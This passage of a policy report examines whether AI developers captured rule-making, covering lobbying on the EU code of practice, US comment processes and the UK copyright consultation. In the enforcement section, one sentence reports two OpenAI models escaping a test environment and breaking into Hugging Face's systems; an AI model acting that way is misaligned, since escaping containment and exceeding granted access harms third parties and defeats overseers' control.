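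On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for limits on lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. According to the investigation, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Those listed as model providers could attend the dedicated workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of this list, which also included Mistral.

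The other 350 or so organisations took part through working group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online platform, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though participants said officials sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, described meetings with no chat function, where people could respond to a speaker only with emojis. There were some speaking slots, but the deadline to apply could pass before the document under discussion was available.

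Voting for questions is a reasonable way to run a meeting of several hundred people, but it works badly for a group with an unusual concern, since a question about books will lose to one that affects everybody. Groups could have overcome this by agreeing on questions beforehand, but they didn't know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

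A Slido question also doesn't allow the back-and-forth of a conversation. If a company tells a chair that a test is impossible, the chair will probably ask a follow-up question, and the company can answer with different wording. Participants outside the workshops could not contradict such claims because they did not hear them. The organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops, but participants told the two campaign groups that they never received any. Civil society had long asked for its own workshop and got one only after the third draft. By then, van der Geest said, the organisers were telling participants that only minor changes were possible.

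Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in private in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the number of organisations, but the campaign groups were comparing what each participant could do, and developers could do more. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with workshops reserved for providers, unless access means only the right to send in comments.

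The workshops had a legitimate purpose, because only the developers knew how their training and testing worked, and the chairs needed to find out whether a company could carry out a proposed measure. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. But the Commission could have held the workshops and published the minutes, which would have let outside experts check whether a measure was as impractical as a company claimed.

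Access seems to have narrowed further as the drafting closed. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage. Everyone else had sent their last comments in March and had no new text to read.

### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells services built on the models of several large developers. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000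 a year and can give input on its research priorities, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. The last task matters most because, when hundreds of organisations send in comments, whoever writes the summary can influence which objections reach the chairs. This would be information capture if the consultants had used the summaries to help their clients, but nobody has published a summary that left out or distorted an objection.

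Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring and that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the ties could still be problematic from a democratic point of view, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared these ties and what the Commission had done to check.

The two groups got no answer from the Commission, and in June 2025 they announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. The Ombudsman had already warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market.

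The complaint has no publicly known outcome. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three open inquiries on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and this complaint was not one of them. Her office may have closed the case by then, or never opened an inquiry. Any finding would have come long after the code was finished.

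### What changed between the drafts

The table tracks four provisions through the successive drafts and compares what companies asked for with what they got. Developers won the most on data bought or downloaded from others, and the least on external evaluation.

| Provision | Early drafts | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | An optional risk | Still off the list of required risks, but developers must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
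| External evaluation | Independent experts test models with systemic risk | Required before release, with exceptions | Required before release, with exceptions |
| Datasets from third parties | Check that they respect copyright | Make reasonable efforts to obtain information | No specific measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Use proportionate technical safeguards, and prohibit infringing uses |

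The campaign groups' best evidence concerned the change to how the code treated discrimination. The second draft separated risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk would have to assess from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. It kept large-scale, illegal discrimination in the mandatory group. Google and Microsoft then sent member states papers, with identical wording, asking the drafters to move it to the optional category. The chairs did so in the third draft, under which a developer would have to examine discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

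This dated sequence of events supports a claim of influence. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, though they may both have copied a text from a trade association. But the drafters might have moved discrimination even if Google and Microsoft had said nothing, because there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and a small, old model can discriminate as easily as a powerful new one. However, the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list without going beyond the Act.

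Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, that they were greatly concerned about the change. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the lawmakers who had shaped the Act also objected publicly that the Commission might weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen too. The final code gave these critics part of what they wanted. It requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This brings discrimination back into the required search, but the developer decides whether its model poses that risk.

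Companies lobbied hardest over copyright. In a paper to the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, called the copyright chapter "make or break". A non-profit representative who followed the drafting said companies had also resisted external evaluation, but not nearly as hard. The second draft would have made developers run copyright checks on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof by making developers prove they had complied. The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final code dropped the measure.

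The companies got what they asked for here, in stages that are easy to trace. It is harder to say whether the public lost. A dataset may contain billions of items with no record of who owns them, and a university spin-off could find the checks harder to afford than Google would. But checking datasets that pass from one company to another would help authors whose books are in pirated collections. Developers still have to obey copyright law, but authors often can't tell whether a developer has used their work. The European Writers' Council asked for a public list of every copyrighted title used in training, which neither the code nor the Act requires.

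The chairs made concessions on only some parts of the chapter. The third draft called for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, but the final version requires developers to use technical safeguards to prevent it. Developers must also not bypass paywalls when crawling the web, must respect machine-readable signals that exclude crawlers, and must give copyright holders a contact point for complaints.

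### The case for the drafters

The code's requirement for external evaluation is the best evidence that the developers did not control the text. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, but the chairs restored some outside scrutiny. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early and openly and still can't find a qualified evaluator.

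Developers could abuse those exceptions, since they make the first judgement about both similarity and qualifications. Even so, the requirement survived three drafts, despite the companies' argument that the code went beyond the Act. The independent experts had the power to secure it, unlike small firms and campaigners, because the experts wrote the text and no company could veto any of it.

Some companies saw the chairs as opponents. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, describes the working groups as led by members of civil society and warns of overly prescriptive and "possibly dangerous" rules. In April 2025, Europe's leading digital trade associations also pressed for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" code in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). That month, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission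 a letter opposing the draft, Euronews (2025) reported. The chairs kept external evaluation despite this pressure from companies and the US government.

The change on discrimination and the loss of dataset checks point the other way. The drafts suggest that companies influenced particular provisions but could not dictate the whole text. If those changes harmed the public, they would count as weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a code with outside testing and a copyright chapter is still better than no code. A firmer conclusion would require knowing the chairs' reasons for each change. The chairs published general explanations with their drafts, but participants had no right to a reasoned reply to particular objections.

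Taking part had a drawback for the groups that lost, because the Commission could still count them among its 1,000 stakeholders. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Another civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying in let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might allow the minimum requirements to fall even lower.

### A gap that nobody would close

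A dispute about energy shows how hard it was to correct the code once the chairs had finished. The Act requires developers to document how much energy a model consumes, but the code excuses them in some circumstances when they lack the data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout its passage, called this a loophole and asked the Commission to fix it while assessing whether the code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

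The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code anyway. The Commission said it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. In October 2025 Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption contradicted the law (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). Anjinho opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed it on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

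The chairs' independence protected them from companies, but it also separated them from the lawmakers who had passed the Act. An elected lawmaker who believed the code contradicted the Act could not get officials to change the code, and the Ombudsman could only encourage them. There is no evidence that a company asked for the energy exemption, so it may be a drafting decision about missing data rather than a result of capture.

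### Who signed and who refused

The day after the code's publication, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic had also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules as overreach.

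Meta refused to sign the code, despite the concessions in the third draft. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and it said that the final version created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta's refusal and xAI's decision to sign only one of the three chapters suggest that the code still contained duties a large developer would rather avoid.

Google and Microsoft may have signed the code because they had removed the parts that would have hurt them, or because the remaining duties were close to what they already did and they expected signing to make their relationship with the regulator easier. Both explanations are probably partly true. The public would have gained no more from a code that every developer refused to sign than from one the developers had written.

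### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over new models on 2 August 2026 and will gain them over models already on the market a year later, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, 2025, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its availability, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

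On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected developers to have their documents ready, and either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means. If the office uses the code this way, changes that Google and Microsoft won in the drafting could also lower the standard for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

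The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and downstream firms. A company that builds on a model can now report that the developer has not given it proper documentation. Downstream firms can therefore use what they learn from their own products, but unlike the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, they can't take enforcement action themselves. Only the AI Office can impose a penalty, so a developer still only has to persuade one regulator.

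Developers still have an information advantage over regulators, despite the new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing wider criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement.

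New regulators often have a small staff and a slow start, so neither is evidence of capture. Capture would be plausible if companies persuaded the office not to act on evidence that a developer was breaking the rules. The August 2026 requests are too early a step to show how the office would behave in such a case.

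## Federal requests for comment in the United States

People who commented on the EU's code of practice had no right to a reasoned reply. American law does require federal agencies to answer significant comments when they write binding regulations, and a court can strike down a regulation if they don't. On AI, however, agencies have mostly issued requests for information, which don't require them to respond to comments.

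### When an agency has to answer

Congress often passes a broad statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone send written comments, consider them, and state the basis and purpose of the final rule. This procedure is called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

The Act mentions only a duty to consider comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) describes how the courts added a duty to reply. When agencies began to make much more policy through rules in the 1960s and 1970s, judges held that an agency had not reasoned properly if it left important objections unanswered. In 2015 the Supreme Court treated the reply as a required step in making a rule. An agency may still reject every comment, but it must give reasons for rejecting the significant ones.

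*DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 8.27 million federal comments, includes an example from a rule on renewable fuel. Petitioners wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to move a legal obligation from refiners and importers to companies further down the supply chain. The EPA refused because the petitioners had not shown that the programme would work better. It added that the companies some commenters had suggested did not fit the statute's categories of refineries, importers and blenders. The petitioners could dispute these reasons in court.

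An agency issues a request for information earlier, when it wants ideas or evidence and may not have decided to propose anything. There is no draft to object to, and usually no binding decision for a court to review. The 2024 consultation on open-weight models and the 2025 request on the AI Action Plan both worked this way. In the 2025 request, the government promised only that comments would be "taken into consideration". Comments at this stage can influence what an agency drafts, but commenters cannot require the agency to respond.

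### Whose comments change rules

Researchers have studied comments on environmental, financial and other rules for decades. The first studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) then examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Other groups may therefore weaken business influence by taking part, even if they don't get the changes they ask for.

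Commenters are much more likely to get a reply from an agency than a change to its rule. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance significantly less often. Objections to a rule's legal basis drew the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

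*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Some of these rejections must have been justified, since commenters contradict one another and an agency can't satisfy them all.

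Large numbers of comments carry little weight by themselves. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research which found that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent very long ones that seemed designed to fill the record for later lawsuits. Copies of the same letter all make the same argument, so an agency can answer them with one response. Industry also organises mass comment campaigns. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* lists 691 campaigns by sponsor, of which environmental groups ran 411 and agriculture, energy and other industries ran 198.

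The make-up of a coalition may matter more than the number of letters. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when the comment comes from a coalition of different kinds of organisation. This supports the case for broad participation, but a varied coalition can include the regulated firms, as the campaign for open-weight models did.

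Comments may also account for fewer of the changes to a rule than most of this research assumes. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied individual requirements, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, in EPA rules proposed and finalized between 2010 and 2022. They used a language model to match about 70,000 comments to 12,243 proposed requirements and found that commenters had addressed only 684 (5.6%). Most of the EPA's revisions therefore concerned requirements that nobody in the sample had mentioned. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5% of the others, but the difference between requirements in the same rulemaking could have been due to chance. Opposition did not lead to more revisions than support.

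Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, because people differ in their ability to find the clause that affects them and write something specific about it. Their evidence has a large gap, though, because more than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments. Organisations often put their detailed demands in attachments, so experts may have commented on some of the requirements that seemed to attract no comment.

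### The evidence that commenters supply on AI

Tran and colleagues tested whether businesses use comments on AI for information capture. If companies were trying to dominate the record, their comments might contain more technical evidence than anyone else's.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request for information. Each docket they kept had to be closely related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short comments, duplicates and supplementary attachments. Their main model of evidence types lists only 26 dockets, so the other 14 may have had no comments left.

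The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations, with separate instructions for comments that used hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked the results against 101 documents marked up by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six types.

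Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length, accounting for differences between organisations and between dockets. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table gives the other groups' rates as multiples of the business rate.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 |
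| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 |

Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did. The universities' rate is 8.16 in a chart and 7.84 in the text. Civil society groups cited more of every kind of source than businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites, a category that includes news reports, company blogs and technical reports.

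Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.33 times the rate of businesses and government documents at 2.29 times, though their use of research did not differ significantly from that of businesses. Their total citations did not differ significantly from those of universities, civil society or government bodies. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave their associations to address regulators in legal terms. A company that cites four sources under its own name may also be paying for an association's heavily footnoted comment, so the figures for businesses alone understate how many sources industry cites.

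The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had done in public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced 54.8% of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

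Preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 41.9% of the research citations. No group relied on them significantly more than another after adjusting for differences between organisations. Of the distinct preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Businesses stood out only in an exploratory comparison of citations to an organisation's own research, where preprints made up 64.1% of business self-citations and 38.5% of university ones. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. The paper also suggests at one point that businesses cite their own research most often, but according to its own figures, universities do so far more.

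### Whether this rules out information capture

Tran and colleagues find little support for the common suspicion that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Businesses did not supply more technical evidence or cite research more often than other commenters. Companies called for evidence-based policy but gave officials less evidence than their critics did.

But the model controls for comment length, so it cannot detect one form of information capture, in which a company overwhelms officials with a longer comment. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments such as reports, which could help fill a record in the way Holm and Goodwin describe. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so the exclusion probably made little difference to the averages, but a few enormous files could still matter to the officials who had to read them.

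Citations are also a poor measure of the information that only a developer has. A company can describe its own test results or the cost of complying with a proposal without citing anything. If officials rely on those claims because nobody else can check them, the company has an information advantage even over a university that cites 20 papers.

The researchers excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of the total. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of citations and probably does not affect the comparison between businesses and universities. But the only individuals left in the results are the unusual ones who wrote at length, so the study can't show whether agencies listened to people who sent short comments.

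The study measures what commenters supplied, not what effect it had. Many of the dockets never produced a regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with commenters' requests. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options before policymakers, and they class businesses as advocates for a particular position. The data do not establish this distinction, because a campaign group can cite many kinds of source to support a single demand, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations or which options they endorsed.

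### The request on the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to prepare an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 6 February and gave the public until 15 March to reply, in no more than 15 pages. It invited views on any AI topic, including risks, regulation, privacy and intellectual property. People could ask for stricter rules, but they would be arguing against the plan's stated purpose, which was to enhance American "AI dominance" and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation.

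In April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments and presented the "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted 10,068 submissions. Individuals sent 9,313 of them, or about 93%, the same share as in the whole of *DOCKET*. However, individuals sent only 36% of the replies to an Australian AI consultation, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of three countries. The study links such differences to how governments reach out to people, how they design their consultations, and what the public is worried about.

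About 95% of individuals' submissions on the Action Plan concerned AI and copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of them to be extremely short and without substance. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to classify all the submissions and discarded only 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. They kept hundreds that offered no detailed proposal but called the use of copyrighted work theft or wanted AI development to stop. Officials reading the comments also had to decide which ones to take seriously, and nobody outside the government knows how they did so.

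The leading developers wrote detailed submissions. OpenAI asked the administration to declare that AI training is fair use, which in American law allows some copying without permission. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025), OpenAI also wanted relief from state AI rules and looser export rules, and Google's response largely echoed these points. Google argued that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data", as Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reported.

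Developers disagreed on some issues. Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and found that the industry was generally silent on safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. Anthropic wanted strict export controls, and mandatory tests for developers if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. Meta opposed export controls on open-weight models. Among civil society groups, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted enforceable bias audits, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted public notice and comment to help weed out unsuitable AI tools in government.

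### What the plan adopted

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. Its recommendations had no legal force, but Trump signed three executive orders the same day that put parts of it into effect. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), compared the plan with about 755 comments from organisations. The table combines the analysis's findings with the requests described by Carvão and colleagues and in the press reports.

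| Issue | OpenAI and Google | Individuals and civil society | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Allow training on copyrighted work as fair use | Nearly all individuals feared infringement | No mention |
| State AI laws | Federal preemption | Civil society tended to welcome state experiments | Consider limiting some federal funds for states with burdensome rules |
| Privacy | Google saw privacy law as a possible obstacle to training | Many organisations wanted a national privacy law | No new privacy law |
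| High-risk uses | Google wanted rules in proportion to the risk of each use | Enforceable audits and impact assessments | No guardrails for high-risk uses |

The plan also promised faster permits for data centres, a stronger electricity grid, training for workers and support for open-weight models. Organisations of many kinds had asked for investment in education and infrastructure. Many had also supported NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The plan kept the framework but called for removing its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

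On regulation, the result was much closer to what the large developers wanted than to what civil society wanted. That is a reason to investigate, but, as Carpenter argues, a match between a policy and one group's wishes does not establish capture. The administration had committed to removing barriers to AI before any company replied. It may even have influenced the companies' submissions, since they had reason to present their existing wishes in terms the new government would like. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's order.

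The plan also departed from the companies' requests. The administration gave high priority to opposing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had emphasised, and went further than most comments on export controls. The plan did not include the declaration on fair use that OpenAI had requested, although Trump said in his speech announcing it that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. OpenAI and Google also did not get full preemption of state laws. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) stated that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

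The plan's silence on copyright does not prove that the government ignored the individual commenters. The artists did not get the protection they wanted, and neither did the companies get their declaration. Officials may have left out fair use because thousands of artists had objected or because courts were already considering the question, and the comments cannot show which explanation is right.

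Better evidence would be a draft of the plan from before March, or a record of which suggestions officials adopted and why. The consultation made such evidence harder to find. Every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse the submission "without attribution", so officials could copy a sentence without naming its source. They also had no duty to explain why they left out copyright, the subject of nearly 9,000 comments. In a rulemaking where copyright was relevant, one well-argued comment on it could have obliged the agency to reply.

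The plan recommended another request for information, this time about federal regulations that hinder AI innovation and adoption. It did not recommend one about harms that existing regulations fail to prevent.

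## The United Kingdom's consultation on copyright and AI

In early 2025 nearly 9,000 people wrote to the US government about AI and copyright and got no answer. That same winter the UK government consulted on the same subject and received more than 11,000 replies, most of them hostile to its plan. A year later it withdrew the plan. This is the clearest case so far of a government abandoning its preferred policy after an open consultation, but the government also faced a campaign by creators in Parliament and the press, and many developers disliked the plan.

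### The opt-out plan

Training a model usually involves copying articles, songs, photographs and other works. In the UK, this generally requires the copyright owner's permission, although there is a narrow exception for non-commercial research. On 17 December 2024 the government proposed a much wider exception. It would let developers copy any work they had lawful access to, including anything freely available online, unless the owner had opted out in a form that software can read. A newspaper might do this by adding an instruction for AI crawlers to its website. In return, developers would have to disclose more about their training data. The EU already had a similar exception.

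The previous government had gone further, deciding after a 2021 consultation to allow copying for any commercial purpose with no opt-out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It dropped the idea after what Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright* describes as intense lobbying by the creative industries.

It is harder to establish who asked for the opt-out. UK departments publish lists of ministers' outside meetings, but the entries give only a brief subject, not what anyone requested. The best evidence is companies' consultation responses, which the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a broad exception with no opt-out. Google supported a modified version of the government's plan, plus a separate exception for research. techUK, a trade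 association, said some of its members saw the plan as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep the UK competitive. Companies may have asked for the broad exception as a bargaining position, since they already knew the government's preference. Even so, their responses count against the suspicion that developers dictated the plan.

The revolving door between government and industry provides little more evidence of capture. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, wrote the government's AI action plan of January 2025, which also called for copyright reform. In September 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, objected in a letter to his staying on as chair of a public research agency (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). He resigned from that post within days, the science minister told her (McDonald,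 2026). Onwurah's letter did not mention copyright, and Clifford's taking a job at Anthropic 20 months after the plan does not show that the company influenced his advice.

### Four options and 11,520 replies

The Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* ran until 25 February 2025. Its online form first asked whether respondents agreed that the opt-out exception was most likely to meet the government's objectives, and then which option they preferred. If this order influenced any answers, it probably favoured the government's plan.

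| Option | Online replies only | Online and email replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception, no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |
| 3. Exception with opt-out (preferred by the government) | 3% | 3% |

The online figures come from the UK Government's progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For the 2026 report, officials added the preferences from 1,410 emails. If both sets of percentages are shares of all replies, only about 430 of the emails backed option 1, and about as many backed option 0. People who wrote emails were therefore less united than people who filled in the form, though some emails named no option. The gap between the two options is also smaller than it looks, because many supporters of option 1 were content with the existing law and mainly wanted help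 enforcing it, above all by making developers disclose what they had copied.

The percentages give every reply the same weight, so a trade association with thousands of members counted the same as a single illustrator. More than 3,000 replies, which the UK Government puts at just under a third of the total, followed templates that campaigners had distributed. Officials counted each of these separately. Even if every template reply had backed option 1, excluding them all would still have left option 1 with more than 70% support.

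About 80 officials read the replies without using AI and recorded the arguments as well as the preferences. They acknowledged that the totals partly reflected the large response from creators. Most technology companies that replied favoured one of the two exceptions. Because the respondents weren't a random sample, the result shows how strongly creators felt but not what the British public wanted.

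### The campaign in the press and the House of Lords

On the day the consultation closed, newspapers ran the same protest on their front pages and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of near silence. Elton John and Paul McCartney became the plan's best-known critics. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, said in ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026) that the concerns extended well beyond such famous artists.

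Creators also found allies in the House of Lords. In the first half of 2025, the Lords repeatedly amended a government bill on the use of data so that developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works they used. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led the effort. The government used its majority in the Commons to remove the amendments each time. The Lords eventually gave way in return for a duty on ministers to report. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes this compromise.

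Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act gave ministers nine months from 19 June 2025 to publish their report. They had to consider all four options, assess the economic effects on copyright owners and developers of every size, and make proposals on disclosure, licensing and enforcement. The Lords forced the UK government to give reasons, which the consultation alone would not have done.

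### What the government decided

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred option. It cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and developments in technology and in other countries.

The UK Government described two ways the plan could have failed. If opting out was easy, the owners of the most valuable works would opt out, and developers would gain little. If it was hard, large companies would manage it but individual artists would not, so the result would resemble the broad exception. Officials could not predict which would happen. They also doubted that either version would bring much AI training to the UK, because large developers mostly train their models in the United States and could continue to.

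The creators stopped the plan but got little of what they had asked for:

| Who asked | Request | Decision in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, the Startup Coalition | A broad exception | Not "at this time" |
| Google | A modified opt-out exception | Opt-out plan no longer preferred |
| Creative industries | A legal duty to disclose training data | Work on best practice, with legislation possible later |
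| Some copyright owners | Apply UK copyright rules to models trained abroad | No change for now |
| Libraries, universities, life sciences firms | A wider exception for research | Gather more evidence |

More than 90% of those who answered the question on disclosure agreed that developers should reveal the sources of their training material. The government agreed that more transparency would help creators but did not propose a law. Fairhurst wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" to wait and see how court cases, the economy and other countries' rules develop.

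### A defeat for developers, or a victory for another industry

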